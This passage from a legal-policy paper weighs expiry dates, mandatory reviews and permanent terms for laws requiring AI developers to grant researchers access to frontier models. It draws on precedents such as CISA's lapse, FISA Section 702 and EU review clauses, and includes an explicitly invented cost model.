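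The refusal therefore reflects a careful assessment, but of a narrow legal question rather than the merits of AI research. It also shows how hard it is to prove that a rule has prevented research, because a scientist who drops an idea in the first week leaves no paper and usually no record. If an access duty expired every few years and researchers had to show what they would lose without it, they could at least point to finished studies. Proving the need for a kind of access that nobody had yet received would be much harder.

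### The round that ends in 2027

The current round suggests that fast renewal works well until a determined opponent appears. The U.S. Copyright Office had received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions by August 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). One came from the security researchers Blaze and Bellovin, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. In October the Register said she intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions for three more years from October 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the exemptions on the fast track include security research and text and data mining by academic researchers.

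The exemption left out lets hospitals and independent technicians bypass locks to repair medical devices. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, filed its objection too late in the previous round. This time it filed on time and included sworn statements from company executives. Philips and a group of entertainment associations also objected. AdvaMed argued that the software for servicing a machine is a separate work from the software that operates it, and that manufacturers sell access to it separately. The Office decided that the new evidence might make its earlier record unreliable, so supporters now have to argue their case again. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' answers are due on February 22, 2027.

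*DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* (Weld 2026) reports that a federal appeals court had rejected an industry challenge to the same exemption eight weeks before the Office's decision. The manufacturers lost in court but got another chance because the exemption was temporary. The exemption may still survive, and new evidence is a proper reason to reconsider it. But a repair firm has to pay to defend the exemption each time a manufacturer raises a new point, and the manufacturer can usually afford more lawyers.

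An AI developer would be in a similar position if an access duty needed renewal. It could submit executives' statements about trade secrets and security that researchers might be unable to check without the access in dispute. However, Section 1201 exemptions protect people from being sued for breaking a lock without making the manufacturer help them, while an access duty would require the developer to supply models, staff time and computing power. This would cost the developer more, so developers would have more reason to fight renewal.

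### A cybersecurity law that lapsed during a shutdown

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious server, with each other or with the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, hours before a government shutdown began.

The Trump administration and most of the affected industries supported renewing the law, and a House committee had unanimously approved a ten-year extension that month. But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, opposed a simple extension. He wanted limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accused of helping to censor online speech. The dispute was mainly about the agency's other work rather than whether companies should be able to warn each other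 about hackers.

The act was out of force for about six weeks. On November 12, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, in the law that ended the shutdown, and in February another spending law extended it to September 30, 2026. Congress did not base either extension on a finding that the act worked, though evidence was available. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had reported that use of the government's automated sharing system had fallen sharply. A serious review might have asked whether the legal protection was failing to encourage sharing or whether companies simply preferred other channels, but Congress extended the act without answering that question.

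The drafters had at least prepared for a lapse by keeping the legal protections for information that companies shared before the end date. An access law with an expiry clause would need a similar provision. Without one, an evaluator halfway through a study could lose the right to finish it, and a developer could become less sure that the evaluator still had to keep its secrets.

The act differs from an access duty because companies share information voluntarily and benefit from the protection. Its lapse is a more worrying precedent for that reason. If Congress can let a law expire when companies, the White House and both parties support it, a law that powerful companies want to see expire could lapse more easily. Those companies would only have to help one well-placed senator delay the renewal vote, rather than persuade a majority to repeal the law.

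### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. Congress created this power in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in December 2012, January 2018 and April 2024.

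Lawmakers had much better evidence before the 2024 renewal than in the cybersecurity case. A court opinion made public in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused a database containing Section 702 material more than 278,000 times. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported the same year that the programme was valuable but posed serious privacy risks. A majority of its members recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' communications.

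Congress used some of this evidence. The House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212–212 tie, but the final law tightened the FBI's rules for searches. It also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. Congress set the law to expire again after only two years, in April 2026, partly to satisfy members who wanted another chance to change it. The renewal therefore reflected a real debate about the law's merits, though both critics and supporters of surveillance had reasons to dislike the result.

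Congress was late in renewing Section 702 despite its expiry date. The law was due to expire at the end of 2023, but lawmakers attached a four-month extension to a defence bill. The Senate then passed the full renewal shortly after the extended deadline, in the early hours of April 20, 2024. A lapse would have had little immediate effect, because the surveillance court had already approved the programme for another year. This reduced the pressure on Congress to meet the deadline.

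Congress has let other surveillance powers lapse. The Patriot Act's expanded power to obtain business records ended in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on reforms. Renewal is therefore likely but not automatic, even for powers that security agencies say they need.

Gersen's argument about leverage fits Section 702 well. The intelligence agencies want the power and hold most of the information about it, so Congress can demand disclosure as a condition of renewal. With an access duty, by contrast, developers would hold much of the information about how the duty worked, including its costs and the security problems it caused, and many of them would gain if it expired. Congress could not get them to cooperate by threatening to let it lapse, so it would have to require the disclosures in the original law.

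Independent reviewers need some protection from the people they review. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum before the next debate on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A law's expiry date still applies if its reviewers are removed, but lawmakers may have less evidence than they expected when they decide whether to renew it.

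### Review without expiry in the European Union

European Union laws often stay in force while the European Commission has to report on them by set dates. A late report therefore does not interrupt anyone's rights. The record of four well-known laws shows how differently such clauses can turn out:

| Law | When the Commission had to report | When it reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
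| Database Directive (1996) | By the end of 2000, then every three years | Full evaluations in December 2005 and April 2018 | Lawmakers narrowed the right in question in 2023 |
| Data Retention Directive (2006) | September 15, 2010 | April 18, 2011 | The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 |
| Roaming Regulation (2007), which also had an expiry date | December 30, 2008 | September 2008 | Lawmakers amended and extended it in 2009 |
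| General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | May 25, 2020, then every four years | June 24, 2020, and July 25, 2024 | The Commission proposed a separate law on enforcement in 2023 |

The Database Directive is the clearest failure. It gave database makers a new property right meant to encourage investment. The Commission evaluated it in 2005, about five years late, found no proof that the right had increased database production, and listed repeal as one option. Publishers defended the right, and it stayed. In 2023 lawmakers made clear that it did not cover data generated by connected devices, such as cars and household appliances. With an expiry clause, the right would have ended unless lawmakers voted to renew it, and given the 2005 findings, publishers might have lost that vote.

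The Data Retention Directive made telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. In its evaluation, the Commission said these records were useful to the police, but it also identified serious problems and promised a revision. Nobody was required to act on the evaluation, and the Commission never proposed a revision. Three years after the evaluation, the court found that the directive interfered too deeply with people's privacy.

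The two reports on data protection were only one and two months late. The first found that national authorities needed to handle cross-border cases more efficiently, and three years later the Commission proposed a law to address this. The review plausibly contributed to the proposal, though complaints from regulators and campaigners probably did too.

The Roaming Regulation capped what mobile phone companies could charge for calls abroad. It was due to expire in June 2010, so a late review would have let higher prices return. The Commission reported three months early and proposed changes at the same time. Lawmakers extended the caps and added limits on the price of text messages, and have since renewed and changed the rules several times. The current version runs until 2032.

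These four laws suggest that a review has more influence when lawmakers have to make a decision soon after it. But the roaming rules had other advantages, since millions of voters had seen their phone bills and the Commission could measure success by comparing prices before and after the caps. The four laws are also not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often EU reviews come late or lead to amendments.

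An access duty has no equally simple measure of success. A regulator could record how many researchers applied, how long they waited, what developers refused and how many studies were published. But one confidential evaluation that stopped a dangerous release might matter more than ten published studies, and a reviewer who relied only on public results would miss it. The European Court of Auditors found in 2018 that the EU institutions lacked common definitions for review clauses, which made it less clear what a review had to deliver. An instruction to "review the access rules by 2030" would leave the same uncertainty, because the reviewer could satisfy it by checking that companies had filed their paperwork, without asking whether anyone had learned anything about the models.

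## Whether access duties should expire, be reviewed or stand

Lawmakers who want an access duty revisited can give the whole duty an end date, let only its details expire, order a review, or let a regulator change the rules as the technology changes. The most important difference between these designs is what happens when nobody acts, because legislatures and agencies often miss their deadlines.

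### Five designs

Suppose a law passed in 2027 gives approved researchers a right to test frontier models, and its schedule requires developers to supply token probabilities. By 2031, some leading models work in a way that doesn't produce them. The table shows what would happen to the outdated schedule under each design.

| Design | What the law provides | If nobody acts by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Full expiry | The right ends in 2031 unless the legislature renews it | Researchers lose all access |
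| Expiry of details only | The right continues, but the schedule ends in 2031 | Researchers keep a right with no settled content |
| Review with a duty to act | By 2031 a regulator must assess the schedule and either amend it or give reasons for keeping it | The old schedule stays, but researchers can ask a court to order a decision |
| Review with a report only | By 2031 an official must report to the legislature | The old schedule stays |
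| Rules a regulator can update | A regulator may change the schedule at any time | The old schedule stays |

If the access duty stands but the schedule detailing it expires, a developer could argue that it owes nothing until somebody writes a new schedule. The statute can prevent this with a general rule that applies in the meantime, such as a duty to provide access adequate for the approved study.

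A duty to act is easier to enforce against a regulator than against a legislature. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but can't dictate the result. Researchers could therefore go to court to force an overdue decision on the schedule. Courts can't make Congress vote, but Congress can set a default that takes effect unless it votes otherwise, as it did for military base closures in 1990. Once the president approved a commission's list of bases, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list.

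A regulator with the power to update access duties can act years before any deadline, but it might also never act. Adding a review date adds little burden and makes it harder for the regulator to forget that it has the power.

### End dates and reviews in current laws and bills

Few of the measures now in force or before Congress put an end date on access itself.

| Measure | What ends or comes up for review | When | Design |
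|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S. 2938) | The federal testing programme | After seven years, unless Congress renews it | Full expiry |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | The override of state laws | After three years, unless Congress renews it | Expiry of a limit on the states |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Minimum rules for safety frameworks | Every year | Review, with a power to update |
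| FRONTIER Act | Computing and financial thresholds | At least every two years | Review, with a power to raise them only |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders | After 45 or 90 days | Expiry, with renewal by one official |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Review with a report |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The system of supervision, then the whole Act | 2028 and 2029, then every four years | Review with a report |
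| California's S.B. 53 | Definitions such as "frontier model" | Every year from 2027 | Review with a report |

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed full expiry in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The developers' duty is to take part in the programme, so that duty would presumably end too.

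The bill avoids some of the usual weaknesses of an end date. A developer could not wait out the seven years, because it could not release a covered model without complying and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Testing would start within 90 days, so little of the period would be lost. The department would also have to propose a permanent system within 360 days and update the proposal every year, which would give Congress several versions before the deadline. The department would hold most of the evidence and probably want renewal, like the intelligence agencies that rely on Section 702.

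The end date in the Great American AI Act draft applied to its override of state laws on AI development. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the Business Software Alliance among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, among those who questioned the override. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers, including Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, signed a letter against it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's objection to the time limit: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

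When pre-emption is about to expire, technology companies that want a single national rulebook have to persuade Congress to act. Researchers, who have far less money, have to do the same when an access duty is about to expire. A federal law could restore the states' power if its access duties lapsed, which would give companies a reason to want those duties renewed.

The draft's sponsors were also willing to set another end date for the cybersecurity information-sharing law after it lapsed in 2025. Their draft would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

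The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no end date for its access duties or its override of state law. It requires a yearly review of the minimum rules for developers' safety frameworks but sets no review schedule for the rules on licensed verifiers. Those rules include the minimum requirements for assessments, which largely determine whether a verifier tests a model or only reads about it. Congress would receive regular reports on safety incidents, emergency orders and the market for verifiers, but the bill doesn't require them to cover whether auditors and verifiers got the access they needed or learned anything from it.

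The EU's scheduled reviews also need not cover researcher access. The European Commission's *Article 112* page describes a yearly check of two lists, prohibited practices and high-risk uses, neither of which concerns outside access to general-purpose models. In the report due by August 2, 2028, the Commission must consider how to make supervision more effective. That report is the natural place to ask whether the AI Office's powers to gain access to models have worked, but the law doesn't require the Commission to ask. In its 2026 report on the two lists, the Commission left out the broader areas that group the high-risk uses because the law does not require a review of those until 2028. It will probably examine access, too, only if the law requires it.

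The Code of Practice is easier to change than the AI Act because the legislature does not have to vote. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and help with revisions "as appropriate", which leaves the timing open. A revision could add token probabilities or activations to what independent researchers receive, or remove something they already have. Signatories would presumably have to agree to any new version before it bound them.

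The SAFE AI Act, one of the newer American bills, may well include a way to update its rules. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the document does not explain how.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter would need reapproval every ten years. If reapproval depended partly on how a company had treated outside researchers, the company would have a reason to cooperate as the date approached. The FRONTIER Act's yearly registration could create the same incentive sooner if the Under Secretary could refuse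 to renew it for a developer that had denied access.

### The case for an end date

The best reason to end an access duty automatically is that it may become obsolete in ways a regulator can't fix. An agency can replace a schedule, but if the statute itself says "API" or sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, only the legislature can change that unless the law says otherwise. An outdated duty costs developers money and can also mislead the public, since a company could truthfully report that evaluators had all the access the law requires even after that access had stopped revealing the main dangers.

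Lawmakers will also know much more in a few years. A Congress voting in 2033 could look at several years of audits, refusals, leaks, costs and published studies, so it would be strange to make the earliest, least informed vote permanent.

Without an end date, Congress may never use this information, even though it could. Eleven bills from the Great American AI package cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that month, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." An end date gives Congress a deadline for considering the subject, whether or not its leaders have time for it.

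These arguments are strongest when the legislature is guessing, as it would be with a detailed list of technical means. They are weaker for a short statement that approved researchers may test powerful models, because much less of it can go out of date.

### The case for a duty without an end date

A temporary duty gives developers a reason to delay. The July FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier might not apply for about 18 months, and most of the SAFE AI Act would start just as late, according to Hashim and colleagues. If either law ended three years after it passed, half its term would pass before the main duties applied. A developer that spent the next year in court over what a verifier could see would then have to comply for only six months.

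The same delay would leave Congress with little of the new information an end date is meant to produce. If a verifier began work after 18 months and reported every six months, its first report would arrive two years after the law passed. A reviewer who needed a year to prepare advice for the renewal vote might have to start with only one report on each developer.

A short expiry date would also give auditors less reason to invest. A hypothetical firm that spent $20 million on staff, secure offices and a licence, then earned $6 million a year above its running costs, would need three years and four months to recover its money. If contracts started 18 months after the law took effect, the firm would earn $9 million under a three-year law, leaving it with an $11 million loss, and $33 million under a seven-year law. It might still enter the market if it expected the shorter law to be renewed,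 but it would probably charge more to cover the risk.

A large consultancy would lose less than a specialist if the access duty ended, because it could move its staff to other work. A short-lived law would therefore tend to favour firms that sell other services to AI developers, and those firms are the hardest to keep independent.

An expiry date also puts long studies at risk. A doctoral project may take four or five years, and researchers who want to compare several generations of a model need longer. A transitional clause can let approved studies continue after the end date, but it does not help a team that wants to repeat a finding on a model released later. Students who expect access to end may also choose another subject.

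An end date also gives opponents leverage, because blocking renewal takes fewer votes than repeal. Congress has moved slowly on AI bills, which is another reason to doubt that it would renew a good access duty on time.

Supporters of permanent access duties have a harder time explaining how a bad duty would end. Firms that sell compulsory audits would oppose repeal even if the audits had become a formality.

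### The case for review

A review lets lawmakers correct an access duty while it stays in force. Researchers keep working, auditors can expect the market for their services to continue, and a late review does no immediate harm. A reviewer can also recommend a small change, such as adding an item to the law's schedule, while a legislature facing an end date may only have time to renew the whole law or let it lapse.

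One objection to reviews is that governments ignore them. The EU's Database Directive stayed in force for years after the Commission found no proof that it worked. A report with no deadline for a response is easy to put aside, particularly if it recommends something a powerful industry dislikes.

The law could be drafted to make a review harder to ignore. It could list the questions the review must answer, including how often developers refused access and why, and give the reviewer a right to see the developers' records and the evaluators' unredacted reports. It could then give the regulator six months to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it, and let researchers sue if it did neither. If a change required legislation, Congress's own rules could guarantee a vote within a set period. Supporters of end dates would get the forced vote they want, and the access duty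 would continue if the vote failed. However, either chamber can change its rules, so the guarantee would last only as long as both chambers chose to keep it.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Each one lets developers ask for weaker rules, and a regulator that hears mostly from developers may agree. Frequent changes to the rules also make it harder for evaluators to plan and to compare results from year to year. A regulator that reviewed access every year might spend more time on consultations than on enforcement. Reviewing the details of access every two or three years seems about right, with a faster route for urgent changes.

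### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows which facts the choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that some years after a legislature passes an access duty, the duty still fits the technology with probability 0.7. If it fits, it is worth 10 a year after costs, in any unit. If it does not fit, it costs 6 a year. An end date removes a bad duty 90% of the time but also loses a good one 30% of the time. A review repairs a bad duty 40% of the time and leaves a good one alone. To be cautious, assume that a repair only removes the cost, so that a repaired duty is worth 0. The expected yearly values are:

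permanence = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2

expiry = 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 = 4.72

review = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 6 = 5.92

Review is the best of the three options and expiry is the worst. An end date is more than twice as effective as review at removing a bad duty, but good duties are more likely and more valuable here, so the risk of losing one outweighs that advantage.

The result for expiry depends heavily on how often a good duty would lapse. If q is that probability:

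expiry = 7 × (1 − q) − 0.18

This is more than 5.2 only if q is below about 23%, and more than 5.92 only if q is below about 13%. So on these assumptions, an end date is better than permanence only if Congress would renew a good duty more than about three times out of four, and better than a review only if Congress would renew it more than about seven times out of eight.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

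| Assumption | Permanence | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.20 | 4.72 | 5.92 |
| Expiry loses a good duty only 10% of the time | 5.20 | 6.12 | 5.92 |
| The duty still fits with probability 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.44 | 1.84 |
| A bad duty costs 15 a year | 2.50 | 4.45 | 4.30 |
| Review repairs a bad duty only 10% of the time | 5.20 | 4.72 | 5.38 |
| Review also destroys a good duty 15% of the time | 5.20 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

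An end date is the best option when the duty will probably become outdated, when a bad duty would do great harm, or when renewal is nearly certain. A review that people mostly ignore is still slightly better than no review, but only because the model comparing these options assigns no cost to reviews. A review is worse than a permanent duty if developers use it to destroy good rules more than about 10% of the time.

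How expiry ranks against the other options depends on the chance that a good duty would lapse, which is the least certain input to the comparison. No legislature has had to renew a duty to give researchers access to frontier models. Section 702 and almost all recent copyright exemptions have survived renewal, but the cybersecurity law lapsed. The risk may be greatest for the most valuable duties, because a company has the most to gain from a lapse when evaluators have just found embarrassing flaws in its model.

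We also know little about how often a review would repair a bad duty. The EU laws in the previous section are too few and too different to give a rate, and the rate depends heavily on whether the regulator has to respond. If requiring the regulator to act raised the repair rate to 70%, review would be worth 6.46, and an end date would be better only if a good duty lapsed less than about 5% of the time.

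The values of 10 and 6 are also guesses, but doubling both would not change the ranking, because only their ratio matters. Drafters have some control over the probability of 0.7, because a duty that specifies a purpose will probably fit for longer than one that specifies an API.

The model covers a single deadline, while a real law might face several. If a good duty had a 10% chance of lapsing at each deadline, the chance that it would lapse by the third would be about 27%. Repeated reviews would make repairing a bad duty more likely. If each review had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of repair within three reviews would be about 78%. The model also treats every lapse as permanent, which overstates the harm of temporary ones. A six-week gap like the one in the cybersecurity law would do much less harm than losing the duty for good, though it could still ruin an experiment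 that was under way.

### The right itself

A legislature can choose different designs for different parts of the law. The basic right of access is well suited to being permanent, with periodic review. A briefly worded right defined by its purpose is unlikely to become obsolete, and it is the part that auditors and researchers most need to rely on when they plan.

If supporters can get the votes only by accepting an end date, they should ask for a long term, perhaps seven years, counted from the day the duties begin. The law should protect unfinished studies and developers' secrets if the duties lapse. It should also require developers to give their data to a reviewer at least 18 months before the renewal vote.

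Under Article 97 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's power to amend certain rules, including the computing threshold for the riskiest models, lasts five years from August 2024. It then renews for five years at a time unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers get a regular chance to end the power, but it does not lapse if they do nothing. Congress probably could not let one chamber end an access duty in this way, because the Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

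### The technical means

The list of required channels, tools and working days is the part most likely to go out of date, so a regulator should be able to change it. Congress could extend the FRONTIER Act's yearly review to the minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, which would add little work because the Under Secretary already has to review the framework rules.

End dates make more sense for individual items on the list. The law could require the regulator to renew each item every four years or let it lapse. If the regulator dropped token probabilities by mistake, a researcher could still claim them under the general right when a study needed them. The loss would be smaller than if the whole right expired, and a regulator can correct a mistake faster than Congress can. The items that every study needs, such as a stable version of the model, should stay on the list until the regulator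 replaces them.

### Thresholds

Thresholds need frequent review by someone who can raise or lower them. The FRONTIER Act's two-year interval is long. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, as in the invented example, a model with the same abilities would need only a quarter as much by the next review. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, but would have to publish each determination and the reasons for it, so outsiders could challenge a poor one.

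Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This keeps the decision with elected lawmakers and gives companies more certainty. It is also slow, and the old definition would remain if Congress did nothing. It would be better for the regulator's change to take effect by default after a notice period. Congress could still overturn it by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act.

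When a threshold is lowered, developers newly covered by the law need time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would delay any increase in the threshold for at least 180 days after publication. The same delay would be fair for most decreases, except for a particular model that the regulator had shown to be dangerous.

### Emergency powers

Short end dates work best for emergency orders. An official who suspends a model can do great harm if the evidence is wrong, and may not want to admit the mistake. The developer has a strong reason to challenge the order and can afford lawyers. One official can renew the order without a vote in Congress, so a justified order is unlikely to lapse by accident.

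Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a catastrophe is imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

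A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order early if the danger has passed.

These renewals depend on evidence about whether the suspended model is still dangerous, so someone has to test it. A developer that has fixed the problem will want outsiders to confirm the fix, and the government needs proof if the problem remains. The bill should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and give licensed verifiers and government testers access to it for as long as the order lasts.
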